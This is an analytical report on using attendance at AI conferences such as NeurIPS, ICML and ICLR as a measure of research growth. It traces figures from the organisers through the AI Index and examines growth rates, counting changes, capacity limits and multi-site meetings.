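# AI conference attendance as a measure of the growth of AI research

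## Where the attendance figures come from and what they count

AI conference attendance is the number of people who take part each year in academic meetings where AI researchers present new work. The largest of these meetings drew about 1,400 people in 2010 and more than 26,000 in 2025. Forecasters and policy analysts often treat such growth as growth in AI research itself.

When attendance is used to measure the growth of AI research, it is a proxy for research effort, the amount of work going into the field, which people usually count in researchers or researcher-years. Research effort is hard to count because nobody keeps a complete register of AI researchers. They work in universities, companies and government laboratories under many job titles, and many are students. Attendance is easier to count because conference organisers know how many tickets they sell. In this report, attendance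 means the number of participants a conference reports. The definition is loose because that number is often a count of registrations and may include people who only joined online.

### The conferences

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is the largest of the four conferences that are mentioned most often. It dates from 1987 and focuses on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Older sources use the acronym NIPS, which the board changed in 2018 after some attendees and sponsors protested, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly 8 takeaways from NeurIPS 2018* (2018). The programme consists of talks, poster sessions, tutorials, workshops and a trade exposition. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted for its 2025 meeting (NeurIPS, 2025).

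ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, is held in July and covers many of the same topics as NeurIPS. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, is smaller than NeurIPS but grew very fast in the 2010s. The AI Index (2018), a yearly statistical report on the field, attributed that growth to rising interest in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). CVPR, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, covers systems that interpret images and video. In 2025 NeurIPS drew 26,380 people, ICLR 11,040, CVPR 9,380 and ICML 8,000, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which now publishes the Index.

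In AI, a conference paper is usually the final publication, whereas in many sciences researchers present work at a conference and publish it later in a journal. Other researchers referee AI conference papers, and acceptance counts on a CV much as a journal article does in other fields. Journals still carry more AI papers overall. Stanford HAI counted about 124,000 in journals and about 62,000 at conferences in 2024, with the conference share down from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8%. The latest figure may be a little low, since many papers appear first in online repositories and reach a conference or journal later. Conferences also give researchers an audience for their work. NeurIPS (2026) has a track for presenting and discussing papers already accepted by three journals, which review on their own rolling schedules, and 88 such papers are on the programme for December 2026.

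Stanford HAI's *The 2018 AI Index Report* (2018) explains that the Index sorted its early statistics into measures of "how much" and measures of "how good". Attendance went into the first group, with venture capital investment, and test scores for AI systems went into the second. The Index, the main publisher of attendance figures, therefore presented them as a measure of activity, separate from technical progress. The figures are also cheap to collect and come out every year, and for some conferences they go back to the 1980s, a long run for any statistic about AI.

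### From the organiser to the chart

An attendance figure usually passes through two or three hands before it reaches a reader.

Attendance figures come from the conference organisers, who publish them in fact sheets for the press. The NeurIPS sheet for 2025 lists a total for every year from 2010. The ICML sheet for 2026 goes back to 2017 and, for most years, separates in-person from online attendees. ICML warns that its 2026 figures are correct as of the opening day, 6 July, and may change.

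The AI Index collects these totals. Stanford HAI uses the figures that conferences post online and writes to the organisers of the others. The 2026 edition covers 2010 to 2025 and names 16 major conferences. Its editors ask readers to interpret the data with caution because the totals mix in-person, online and hybrid meetings (which people can attend either way), and because organisers report that exact attendance at online conferences is difficult to measure. An appendix to the 2018 edition gives further warnings. Some organisers could supply only estimates, which the AI Index "accepted as accurate", and some conferences skip years. Organisers also choose their venues more than a year ahead, so the number of places may have little to do with how many people wanted to attend.

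Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, republishes the Index's numbers. Its *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) offers them as a chart and a download, and notes that online and hybrid formats can raise participation and make years harder to compare. It gives figures for eleven of the larger conferences and a total, and leaves out the small ones. The 2025 version, published under the same title, described its set as thirteen conferences, so it helps to record which edition a downloaded file came from.

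In 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence about the future of AI, extended the spreadsheet behind the 2018 Index to calculate growth rates. The resulting page, *AI conference attendance* (2019), gives 27,396 participants at six large conferences in 2018 and 4,754 at six smaller ones, with average growth of 21% a year for the large group. AI Impacts filed the page under "AI inputs", which shows that it meant attendance as a sign of how much is going into the field. The data stop at 2018.

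| Source | Years | What it offers | Use it for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact sheets from NeurIPS and ICML | NeurIPS 2010–2025, ICML 2017–2026 | The organisers' own totals, sometimes with an in-person and online split | Any claim about a single conference |
| AI Index, from Stanford HAI | 2010–2025 | Many conferences side by side, with notes on method | Comparing conferences, or finding a total |
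| Our World in Data | 2010–2025 | The Index's larger conferences as a data file | Making a chart or a calculation |
| AI Impacts | 2011–2018 | A growth rate for the large conferences | Checking a claim that cites its 21% |

Because the sources take figures from one another, agreement between them is weak evidence that a figure is correct. If a forecaster finds the same NeurIPS total in the Index and at Our World in Data, both totals come from a single count, and a mistake by the organisers would appear in both places.

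In a note to its chart, Stanford HAI mentions a "significant spike" in ICML attendance in 2021 and suggests that the online format caused it. The organisers' table instead shows a fall, from 10,806 participants in 2020 to 8,863 in 2021. Where the Index and a fact sheet differ over a single conference, the fact sheet is the better source because it comes more directly from the registration records.

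### Tracing two figures from 2025

The Index's chart shows 26.38 thousand attendees at NeurIPS 2025. The matching line in the organisers' fact sheet reads "Total Registrants: approximately 26382", so the Index and Our World in Data present the number of people who registered as the number who attended.

The same chart lists ICML 2025 at 8.00 thousand, but this figure is a rounded minimum, not a count to the nearest ten people. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives the total as "8,000+", with more than 95% of participants in person, and the plus sign was lost somewhere between the fact sheet and the chart. A year later, ICML's table of past meetings still gave the total as "8,000+".

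The lost plus sign affects comparisons between neighbouring years. ICML reported 9,095 participants in 2024, so the chart shows a 12% drop in 2025. An organiser with more than 9,000 participants would probably have written "9,000+", which suggests that the true figure was between 8,000 and 9,000 and that attendance fell by between 1% and 12%. IROS, a robotics conference, is also listed at exactly 8.00 thousand for 2025, which may well be another rounded number.

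### Registrations and people present

The organisers use "registration" and "attendance" interchangeably. In its 2024 fact sheet, NeurIPS (2024) listed a total of 19,756 under "Registration numbers", with 16,777 in-person and 2,978 virtual registrations. The following year's sheet relabelled the same total "Past Attendance".

ICML uses "registrations" and "attendees" for the same figure. ICML (2024) listed "9,095 Virtual and in person attendees" under a heading about registration numbers, and the 2026 sheet similarly lists 20,456 people in person and 2,333 online. AIhub (2026) reproduced a social media post of 7 July 2026 in which the organisers announced over 20,000 in-person attendees. This figure is very likely the registration count too.

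None of these fact sheets includes a no-show rate or a count of people who arrived. The registration rules give some idea of how the number of registrations could differ from the number of people present. ICML (2026) offered full refunds until 15 June, three weeks before the conference opened, and none afterwards. Someone who dropped out after that date had no financial reason to cancel and probably stayed in the count. ICML also sold workshop places under a separate limit, and it is unclear from the fact sheet whether the 20,456 includes people who came only for the workshops.

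Online registrations are even harder to interpret. NeurIPS says its virtual pass gives access to live streams and videos and a way to interact with other participants, but the holder may watch a week of talks or none. ICML does not require authors to travel to the conference, but a paper with no author attending in person still needs at least one virtual registration. With 6,552 accepted papers in 2026, even a modest share of such papers would account for a good part of the 2,333 people online. Under its 2026 terms, NeurIPS lets participants whose visas did not arrive in time convert an in-person registration to a virtual one, which changes the split between the two but not the total. They can apply for up to a week after the meeting closes.

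Registrations give an upper estimate of how many people attended, with an unknown margin of error. They may be a better measure of growth. If nine in ten registrants turned up every year, registrations and attendance would grow at the same rate. The two rates would differ only if the no-show rate changed, and the organisers publish nothing that would let an outsider check whether it has.

### The NeurIPS 2025 total does not add up

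NeurIPS met in two cities in 2025, with its main site in San Diego and a much smaller one in Mexico City, where NeurIPS (2025) had room for about 500 people. The fact sheet gives approximately 24,500 registrants for San Diego, 463 for Mexico City and 2,366 online:

24,500 + 463 + 2,366 = 27,329

The stated total is 26,382. The parts exceed it by 947, or 3.6%.

Rounding does not explain the discrepancy, because the stated total would require 23,553 registrants in San Diego, which would not round to 24,500. Double counting could explain some of it. According to NeurIPS's *Registration Lottery* page, people waiting for an in-person place can buy a virtual pass in the meantime, so a lottery winner might appear in two columns of the sheet but only once in the total. But 947 such people would make up 40% of everyone online, which seems high. Perhaps the organisers took the numbers on different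 days, with cancellations in between. The fact sheet has no note about the discrepancy.

Whatever the cause of the discrepancy, the last three digits of 26,382 are not meaningful, and "about 26,000 to 27,000 registrations" would be more accurate. Growth since 2024 is 34% using the stated total and 38% using the sum of the parts.

Earlier years show discrepancies of a similar size. For 2018, VentureBeat reported an estimated 8,300 registered attendees, while NeurIPS now lists 8,648. For 2019, the Index gave an expected 13,500, a figure repeated in ICT.Moscow's *AI Index 2019* (2019), while NeurIPS now lists 13,000, which looks rounded. Both gaps are about 4%. The same edition of the Index called 13,500 a rise of 41% over 2018, which implies about 9,600 people that year, about 11% more than NeurIPS now lists. Errors of a few per cent hardly matter in a series that has grown almost twentyfold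 since 2010, but they can easily be larger than a small change from one year to the next.

The next NeurIPS total will need the same care because the 2026 meeting, which opens on 6 December, will be held in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). Each presenting author gets a registration tied to one site, which should limit double counting among authors, but the organisers will still have to add up attendance at three sites and online.

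## Calculating growth from the figures

Forecasters usually express growth over several years as an annual growth rate, the constant yearly percentage increase that would turn the first figure into the last. If a conference reports A₁ people in the first year and A₂ in the last, and n years separate them, the rate g is

g = (A₂ / A₁)^(1/n) − 1

and the doubling time in years is

ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

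where ln is the natural logarithm. NeurIPS went from 1,354 people in 2010 to 26,382 in 2025, a factor of 19.5 over 15 years. The fifteenth root of 19.5 is 1.22, so attendance grew by 22% a year and doubled every 3.5 years.

The n in the formula is the number of steps between years. A series from 2011 to 2018 has eight figures but covers seven years of growth, so n is 7. Averaging the yearly percentages overstates growth when attendance fluctuates. NeurIPS attendance rose 76% in 2020, fell 25% in 2021 and fell another 10% in 2022. Those three changes average +13.5%, but attendance grew from 13,000 in 2019 to 15,390 in 2022, or 5.8% a year.

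The formula uses only the first and last figures, so an error in either one affects the result, though less over a long period. The discrepancy in the NeurIPS total for 2025 changes the calculated growth since 2024 by four percentage points, but changes growth since 2010 only from 21.9% to 22.2% a year.

### The 21% from AI Impacts

AI Impacts calculated its growth rate from six conferences: NeurIPS, CVPR, ICML, ICRA (robotics), and AAAI and IJCAI (both general AI). It left out IROS, which had 2,678 attendees in 2017, because the 2018 figure was missing. The six conferences had 27,396 attendees in 2018. According to AI Impacts, attendance had grown by a factor of 3.76 since 2011, which implies a 2011 total of about 7,290. The seventh root of 3.76 is 1.208, so attendance grew 21% a year, doubling every 3.7 years.

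The page's summary correctly gives the period as 2011–2018, but the text further down gives it as "between 2011 and 2019", although the data stop at 2018. Using eight years instead of seven lowers the calculated growth rate from 21% to 18% a year. Over a decade, 21% a year multiplies attendance by 6.7 and 18% multiplies it by 5.2, so the error would matter in a forecast.

The page also gives the ratio of large to small conferences as 5.9, but 27,396 divided by 4,754 is 5.8. This error doesn't affect the growth rate.

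A bigger problem with citing the 21% today is that, although it fairly describes 2011–2018, growth at these conferences has been much slower since. The same six conferences had about 59,400 attendees in 2025, according to figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition. That is 2.17 times the 2018 total, or growth of 12% a year.

### NeurIPS from 2010 to 2025

The series below comes from the NeurIPS fact sheet for 2025, so it stops before the 2026 meeting.

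| Year | Attendance | Change from previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 1,354 | |
| 2011 | 1,452 | +7% |
| 2012 | 1,676 | +15% |
| 2013 | 1,994 | +19% |
| 2014 | 2,581 | +29% |
| 2015 | 3,852 | +49% |
| 2016 | 5,231 | +36% |
| 2017 | 8,008 | +53% |
| 2018 | 8,648 | +8% |
| 2019 | 13,000 | +50% |
| 2020 | 22,823 | +76% |
| 2021 | 17,091 | −25% |
| 2022 | 15,390 | −10% |
| 2023 | 16,382 | +6% |
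| 2024 | 19,756 | +21% |
| 2025 | 26,382 | +34% |

The growth rate depends heavily on which years one picks:

| Period | Attendance multiplied by | Annual growth rate | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011–2018 | 5.96 | 29% | 2.7 years |
| 2010–2025 | 19.5 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 2022–2025 | 1.71 | 20% | 3.9 years |
| 2019–2025 | 2.03 | 12.5% | 5.9 years |
| 2020–2025 | 1.16 | 3% | 24 years |

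All five rates are correct, and four of them end in the same year with the same figure. The 3% rate is the least useful because NeurIPS met only online in 2020 and drew far more people than in the years before and after. The others are useful for different questions. The 12.5% rate measures growth from the last meeting before the pandemic to 2025, while the 20% rate covers only the recovery since 2022.

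The choice of period greatly affects a forecast. Starting from 26,382 people in 2025, growth of 3% a year would bring NeurIPS to about 30,000 in 2030, and growth of 29% a year would bring it to about 94,000. A claim about attendance growth should therefore state the first and last year, because a percentage alone doesn't show which period it covers.

### Does one exponential fit?

Quoting a single growth rate suggests that attendance grew exponentially, by roughly the same percentage every year. Such growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The NeurIPS series as a whole does not form a straight line, although it comes fairly close up to 2019.

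Between 2010 and 2019, attendance grew by 29% a year. Growth in individual years ranged from 7% to 53%, but the upward trend was clear. If the trend had continued, about 59,000 people would have registered in 2025, more than twice the actual number.

Fitting a line to the logarithms of all 16 figures, not just the first and last, gives a slightly higher growth rate than the formula, 24% instead of 22%. But attendance was below this line every year from 2022 to 2025. The line gives about 33,800 for 2025, and the actual total was 22% lower, so a forecast that extended the line would start from a level NeurIPS has not reached.

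It is more accurate to give two rates, 29% for 2010–2019 and 20% for 2022–2025, and to leave out the years between. The second rate is much less certain because it rests on only three yearly changes, of 6%, 21% and 34%. These increases could be the start of another period of rapid growth, or attendance could be catching up after the pandemic. The 22% rate for the whole period is still a fair summary of how much NeurIPS has grown since 2010, but I would not use it to predict the next few years.

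### Choosing a basket

A claim about the whole field requires total attendance across several conferences, which are together called a basket. Stanford HAI gives a total of 101,120 for 2025, of which NeurIPS makes up 26%. The total counts visits, so someone who went to both NeurIPS and ICML is counted twice.

The attendance total covers 17 conferences, although the text beside the chart names only 16. The figures for those 16 add up to about 94,800. The chart also shows 6,330 people at ACL, a conference on language processing that the text leaves out. Including them brings the sum to 101,140, which matches the total apart from rounding. Our World in Data (2026) also includes ACL in its copy of the data.

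The previous year's basket was smaller. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives a total of 73,260 for 2024, so attendance appears to have grown by 38% in a year. But three of the conferences in the 2025 total contributed nothing to the 2024 figure:

- ICCV, a computer vision conference, meets only in odd years. It added 7,730 people in 2025.
- ACL was not in the 2025 edition's basket. It added 6,330.
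- IUI, a small conference on user interfaces, was not in it either. It added 300.

Together they account for just over half of the apparent increase. Attendance at the 14 conferences with a figure in both years grew 18%, from about 73,300 to 86,800. This is the better estimate because it compares the same conferences.

The same method works over a longer period. The table below adds the 2023 figures from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). A dash means that the conference did not meet or was not among those counted in that edition.

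| Conference | Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 16,380 | 19,760 | 26,380 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 3,760 | 6,530 | 11,040 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 8,340 | 12,000 | 9,380 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 7,920 | 9,100 | 8,000 |
| IROS | Robotics | 3,650 | 5,200 | 8,000 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 7,330 | – | 7,730 |
| ICRA | Robotics | 6,600 | 7,000 | 7,010 |
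| ACL | Language | – | – | 6,330 |
| AAAI | AI in general | 4,470 | 5,150 | 6,290 |
| EMNLP | Language | – | 3,500 | 6,240 |
| IJCAI | AI in general | 1,990 | 2,840 | 2,370 |
| AAMAS, FAccT, UAI, ICAPS and KR | Various | 2,840 | 2,190 | 2,070 |
| IUI | User interfaces | – | – | 300 |
| **Published total** | | 63,290 | 73,260 | 101,120 |
| **13 conferences with figures for all three years** | | 55,950 | 69,770 | 80,540 |

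Whether growth sped up or slowed down in 2025 depends on which conferences the figures cover. The published totals grew by 16% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, while attendance at the fixed basket of 13 conferences grew by 25% and then 15%.

The 15% growth came from two conferences. NeurIPS and ICLR together gained about 11,100 people in 2025, slightly more than the net gain across all 13 conferences. The other 11 were roughly flat as a group, because losses at CVPR and ICML offset large gains at IROS. ICML's 8,000 is a minimum, so its loss may be smaller than it looks. It would be hard to show from these figures that interest in AI conferences in general rose in 2025.

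ICCV meets only in odd years, which inflates the published totals for those years relative to even ones. Stanford HAI reported that total attendance rose 6.7% in 2023, which implies an increase of about 4,000 from about 59,300 in 2022. ICCV, which did not meet in 2022, had 7,330 attendees in 2023. Excluding ICCV, attendance fell by about 6%.

One remedy is to compare odd years only with odd years. The 14 conferences in the 2023 total, including ICCV, had about 88,300 attendees in 2025, which is growth of 18% a year since 2023. The published totals give 26% a year because the 2025 total also includes ACL, EMNLP and IUI.

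Comparing totals from different editions can also give the wrong growth rate, because the editors may revise old figures. Stanford HAI put growth from 2023 to 2024 at 21.7%, which implies about 60,200 attendees in 2023, but the previous year's edition gave 63,290. The editors do not explain the difference. They may have removed ICCV and added EMNLP, which would produce the lower figure if EMNLP had about 4,200 attendees in 2023. Similarly, if the 2026 edition includes ACL's attendance for earlier years, its total for 2024 will be higher than 73,260, and growth to 2025 will be less than 38%.

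It is safest to take the figures for every year from a single edition, which the Our World in Data download makes easy. Growth for a fixed set of conferences can be calculated by adding up attendance in the first and last years for those with figures in both, leaving out ICCV unless both years are odd, and applying the growth formula to the two sums. Subtracting the attendance of the 11 larger conferences in the file from the total gives the combined attendance of the small ones.

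One argument against a fixed basket is that new conferences are part of a field's growth. A basket chosen in 2010 would have missed ICLR, which is now the second-largest conference. Stanford HAI partly attributes the rise of more than 60,000 attendees since 2014 to the emergence of new conferences. That explanation is reasonable for conferences that are new, but not for ACL, an older conference for which the AI Index already had attendance figures in 2018. A good compromise is to add a new conference from the year it started, and an old one only if its earlier figures are also available.

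### Large and small conferences

Attendance at the eight largest conferences in the fixed basket rose 48% between 2023 and 2025, while attendance at the five smallest fell 27%, from 2,840 people to 2,070. These five cover AI agents (AAMAS), fairness and accountability (FAccT), reasoning under uncertainty (UAI), planning (ICAPS) and knowledge representation (KR). UAI fell from 480 to 390 over the two years and KR from 250 to 180, although Stanford HAI describes both, along with ICAPS, as having "stable participation levels".

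The five small conferences have little effect on the total. If all of them had doubled in size in 2025, the fixed basket would have grown by 19% instead of 15%. A total therefore mostly reflects the few largest conferences and is a poor guide to subjects such as planning or knowledge representation. The AI Index had reported a similar split by 2018, when NeurIPS and ICML were growing fastest and conferences on symbolic reasoning (AI based on explicit rules and logic) grew little.

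Comparisons between large and small conferences also depend on when the conferences are sorted by size. The 2018 edition set the threshold at 2,000 attendees, but its main text applies this to 2017 attendance and its appendix to 2018 attendance. ICLR and ACL fell below the threshold, so AI Impacts counted them among its six small conferences. Attendance at those six grew from 4,754 in 2018 to about 18,800 in 2025, or 22% a year, compared with 12% for the six large ones.

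Small conferences grew faster than large ones if the groups are based on size in 2018. Nearly all of the small group's growth came from ICLR and ACL, which had about 17,400 of its 18,800 attendees in 2025. If conferences were grouped by their present size, both would be in the large group, and the small group would show hardly any growth. Grouping conferences by their size at the end of a period favours the large group, because any small conference that grows quickly ends up in it. It is better to group them by their size in the first year and keep the groups unchanged.

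The labels in the published charts do not follow this rule. Stanford HAI put IJCAI among the small conferences in 2024, when IJCAI had 2,840 attendees. Attendance fell to 2,370 the next year, but the 2026 edition moved IJCAI to the group of large conferences. Anyone comparing the two groups across editions should check which conferences are in each.

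## Finding the years that cannot be compared

A fixed basket keeps the list of conferences the same from year to year, but the conferences themselves change. They move online and back, run out of places, meet on different continents and alter how they count attendees. A series break is a year when such a change makes the later figures measure something different from the earlier ones. A growth rate calculated across a break mixes real growth with the effect of the change.

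To look for breaks, compare the organisers' fact sheets for neighbouring years on four points:

| Check | What to look for | What to do if it changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | In person, online or hybrid, and how many people took part each way | Compare in-person figures with in-person figures |
| Counting | Registrations, users of an online platform, or visits to sessions | Use the registration count, or leave the year out |
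| Capacity | Sell-outs, lotteries, waiting lists and registration caps | Treat the figure as a minimum for demand, and calculate growth across the year |
| Place | City, country and number of sites | Wait for another meeting before calling the change a trend |

A sudden jump or fall in attendance is a good reason to check a year, but some years that can't be compared show no such change. NeurIPS attendance grew by a modest 8% in 2018 because the conference had run out of tickets.

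### Format

ICML met online in 2020 and 2021 and has been hybrid since 2022. The figures below come from ICML's 2026 fact sheet, and the 2026 total is the sum of its two parts.

| Year | Place | Total | In person | Online | Change in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Sydney | 2,429 | 2,429 | – | |
| 2018 | Stockholm | 5,019 | 5,019 | – | +107% |
| 2019 | Long Beach | 6,483 | 6,483 | – | +29% |
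| 2020 | Online | 10,806 | – | 10,806 | +67% |
| 2021 | Online | 8,863 | – | 8,863 | −18% |
| 2022 | Baltimore | 7,103 | 4,893 | 2,210 | −20% |
| 2023 | Hawaii | 7,921 | 6,872 | 1,049 | +12% |
| 2024 | Vienna | 9,095 | not given | not given | +15% |
| 2025 | Vancouver | 8,000+ | over 95% | under 5% | −12% to −1% |
| 2026 | Seoul | 22,789 | 20,456 | 2,333 | +153% to +185% |

Attendance peaked at 10,806 in 2020, when the conference was online, and fell to 7,103 in 2022, when it returned to a physical venue. Many people who joined online would probably never have paid for a flight and a hotel, and most of them probably stopped attending when the online format ended. This is much more likely than the field growing by two thirds in one year and losing a third of its people over the next two, as the figures would imply if attendance measured research effort.

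In-person attendance recovered more slowly than total attendance. Total attendance in 2022 was 10% higher than in 2019, but in-person attendance was 25% lower. In 2023 in-person attendance rose 40% while the total rose only 12%, because online participation halved. From 2019 to 2025, in-person attendance grew by about 3% to 6% a year, depending on what "8,000+" in the in-person column stands for.

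The online years distort small conferences even more. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) put UAI's attendance at 2,100 in 2021, when nearly all the conferences met online. UAI had 390 attendees in 2025. The five smallest conferences in the fixed basket together had about 5,700 attendees in 2021 and 2,070 in 2025, a fall of 64% if the calculation starts in 2021. The totals cannot show how much of that fall reflects declining interest in the conferences' subjects.

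At NeurIPS the total has recently understated in-person growth:

| Year | In person | Online | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 13,307 | 3,075 | 16,382 |
| 2024 | 16,777 | 2,978 | 19,756 |
| 2025 | 24,000–25,000 | 2,366 | 26,382 |

The 2025 figure is a range because of the discrepancy in that year's fact sheet. Total attendance grew 27% a year from 2023 to 2025, while in-person attendance grew 34% to 37% a year and online attendance fell by almost a quarter. The in-person rate is better for judging how many people will travel to the conference, and the total rate for how many will take part, in person or online.

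The format labels in the fact sheets are unreliable. NeurIPS marks only 2024 as hybrid in its list of past meetings, although about 3,000 people registered online in 2023. In-person figures can also appear under the wrong year. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2023 in-person figure, 13,307, as the number of attendees in 2024.

### Counting

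The AI Index shows attendance at ICML spiking to 29,540 in 2021, although ICML itself reported a fall to 8,863. Stanford HAI said in a footnote to the Index's 2022 edition that the conference had used the number of session visitors as a proxy for attendees, so someone who went to several sessions was probably counted several times. The two figures agree if participants visited 3.3 sessions each on average, which is plausible for a conference lasting several days.

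The change in counting can explain the figure of almost 30,000. Stanford HAI now gives the online format as the likely cause, but that cannot explain it, because ICML also met online in 2020 and reported far fewer people. ICML had already published the figure of 8,863 in its 2024 fact sheet.

The error distorts the total for the whole field. The Index reported 88,760 attendees for 2021 and described this as "relatively consistent with 2020". With ICML's own figure, the total would be about 68,100, or 23% lower. Growth from 2021 to the 2025 total of 101,120 would then be about 10% a year instead of 3%, without adjusting for differences in which conferences the two editions counted.

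The same footnote describes two other counting problems. IROS let people watch its 2020 online meeting for up to three months, which raised its attendance. AAMAS reported users of its online platform for 2020 but registrants for 2021. Online counts can avoid these problems. For example, the organisers of the Women in Machine Learning workshop at NeurIPS 2021 estimated that 1,486 unique individuals opened the platform.

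Explanations like these tend to get lost when another publisher reuses the numbers. The 2025 version of Our World in Data's chart repeated the remark about a spike but did not mention the session visitors. If a figure looks odd, the edition of the Index published just after that conference is worth checking, because its footnotes are more likely to describe how the organisers counted.

### Capacity

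When a conference sells out, its attendance depends on the size of the venue, and demand could be much higher. Tickets for the main conference at NeurIPS 2018 sold out in under 12 minutes, and attendance grew only 8% that year. Attendance had risen 53% in 2017, and it rose 50% in 2019 after the conference moved from Montreal to Vancouver, so interest is unlikely to have stalled in 2018. The average growth from 2017 to 2019, 27% a year, is more informative than the figure for either 2018 or 2019 alone.

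NeurIPS used a lottery in 2024 to allocate in-person places to people who were not authors. The Vancouver Convention Centre holds about 18,000 people, according to Chen and colleagues, and the 16,777 in-person registrations came to 93% of that. The attendance figure leaves out everyone who lost the lottery. In 2025 about 24,500 people registered for San Diego, more than the Vancouver building could have held. Some of the 2025 growth therefore probably came from demand that NeurIPS could not meet in 2024.

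ICML sold out for the first time in 2026. After looking at the building's logistics and wireless network, it capped in-person registrations "marginally below the legal limit for the venue". It reserved some places for authors, sponsors and workshop organisers, so the general public felt the shortage first. Online registration was not capped, and online participants rose from fewer than 450 in 2025 to 2,333 in 2026. Some of them may have been people who could not get an in-person ticket. The 20,456 people registered in person are therefore best treated as a minimum for the number who wanted to go to Seoul.

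Chen and colleagues see the shortage of places as one sign that a single large annual meeting no longer suits the field. They estimate that AI academics each publish more than 4.5 papers a year, about twice the rate of a decade ago. More papers bring more authors to the conference, but venues have limited space. When places are rationed, students, early-career researchers and people without an institution lose out, though they may gain the most from attending. Chen and colleagues also object to the emissions from travel and the pressure on authors and reviewers. They propose keeping one worldwide system of peer review but having authors present their papers at regional meetings, typically of 500 to 1,500 people, linked online.

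Evidence since the paper came out in August 2025 partly supports the argument about venues. San Diego and Seoul each hosted more than 20,000 people, so the practical limit was higher than it had seemed from Vancouver, but Seoul still sold out. The proposal would also make attendance harder to interpret, because the total would depend on which regional meetings the organisers included. This has already happened on a small scale with NeurIPS 2025. Chen and colleagues describe Mexico City and Copenhagen as parallel sites, but the NeurIPS fact sheet has a figure only for Mexico City, so anyone who went to Copenhagen instead of San Diego is missing from the total.

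### Place

ICML's move from Vancouver to Seoul coincided with the largest one-year rise in its attendance table. Total attendance grew from "8,000+" in 2025 to 22,789 in 2026, an increase of 2.5 to 2.8 times. The rise cannot be due to a backlog of people turned away in earlier years, because general registration had never sold out before. The 2025 meeting used about half of the Vancouver building that NeurIPS had nearly filled seven months earlier.

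Growth in the number of papers can explain much of the increase. Submissions rose from 12,107 to 24,661 and accepted papers from 3,260 to 6,552, so both about doubled. If ICML had drawn as many people per accepted paper as in 2025, attendance would have been between 16,100 and 18,100. That would account for 55% to 66% of the rise, leaving 4,700 to 6,700 attendees unaccounted for.

It would be natural to attribute the rest to Seoul, but going back one more year makes this less convincing:

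| Year | Place | Total attendance | Accepted main-track papers | People per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Vienna | 9,095 | over 2,600 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | Vancouver | 8,000–9,000 | 3,260 | 2.5–2.8 |
| 2026 | Seoul | 22,789 | 6,552 | 3.5 |

Seoul drew about as many people per paper as Vienna. Attendance was unusual in 2025, when it fell although the number of papers grew by a quarter. Visas, the cost of travel or a second machine learning conference in the same city within a year could have kept people away from Vancouver. Three years are too few to establish a normal ratio, and the cap may have held the 2026 figure down. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the jump in 2026 was a recovery from a weak year.

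Location probably mattered too. Stanford HAI found that institutions in East Asia and the Pacific produced 26% of AI publications in 2024 and those in North America 8%, with the origin of another 37% unknown. Many more authors therefore had a short journey to Seoul than to Vancouver. But ICLR's growth did not speed up when it came to Asia. It grew 69% when it moved from Vienna to Singapore in 2025, after growing 74% the year before, when it moved from Kigali to Vienna.

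The effect of visas is harder to assess. A host country's rules can keep out researchers from some countries and make attendance easy for others, but ICML's fact sheets don't give attendance by country. If most of the extra people came from South Korea and its neighbours, location and visas would be the likely causes, whereas a similar proportional rise from every region would suggest growing demand. For now, the figures are consistent with growing demand being the main reason for the rise since 2024, and location explaining part of the difference between Vancouver and Seoul.

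ICML's growth rate depends heavily on the end year. In-person attendance grew 3% to 6% a year from 2019 to 2025, but 18% a year from 2019 to 2026. It would be safer to report the rate through 2025 and describe the 2026 jump separately until ICML has met somewhere other than its 2026 location.

ICML's extra 14,000 to 15,000 attendees will also affect the next AI Index total. If every other conference stayed the same size, attendance across the field would appear to grow by about 15% from the 2025 total of 101,120. The absence of ICCV in 2026 would cancel around half of that gain. Our World in Data expects to update its copy of the data in April 2027.

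### NeurIPS 2026 at three sites

NeurIPS 2026 has its main site in Sydney and satellites in Atlanta and Paris, according to NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page. NeurIPS has never met at three sites before, so its 2026 attendance total will not be directly comparable with those of earlier years. The organisers had not published any attendance figures for 2026 by the day before the conference opened.

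The new format could raise attendance because researchers in Europe and North America can go to a nearer site, and three venues offer more rooms than one. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops (48 in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta), up from 63 at the two sites in 2025. Each contribution accepted by a workshop comes with one reserved registration, so more workshops will probably bring more attendees. Paris may also attract some of the people who went to Copenhagen in 2025, who were not included in that year's count but will be in 2026.

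Other changes could lower attendance. Sydney is a long way from most AI researchers, and ICML's meeting there in 2017 was the smallest in its table. That year ICML was 30% of the size of NeurIPS, compared with 50% in 2019, when it met in California. Cost matters too, since NeurIPS (2026) offers some participants free registration and accommodation but does not pay for flights. There was also a dispute over who could submit papers, because the NeurIPS handbook linked to a US sanctions tool that covered more institutions than the rules required. The organisers later corrected the link and apologised. Some authors may have stayed away anyway, but the effect on attendance is unknown.

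Capacity will be harder to judge than at a single venue because one site can sell out while another has room. NeurIPS guarantees one place per accepted paper at an assigned site and sells places to the public in order of application. Each site has its own waiting list, and a person can join only one. An author assigned to Paris cannot switch to Atlanta even if Atlanta has space. Total attendance could therefore fall short of demand even if one of the three sites has room.

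The count may also be less consistent. Paris takes registrations through a separate website, so the organisers will have to combine records from two systems. Anyone who registered for one location before being assigned a paper slot at another had to cancel and register again, and would be counted twice if the cancelled registration stayed in the records.

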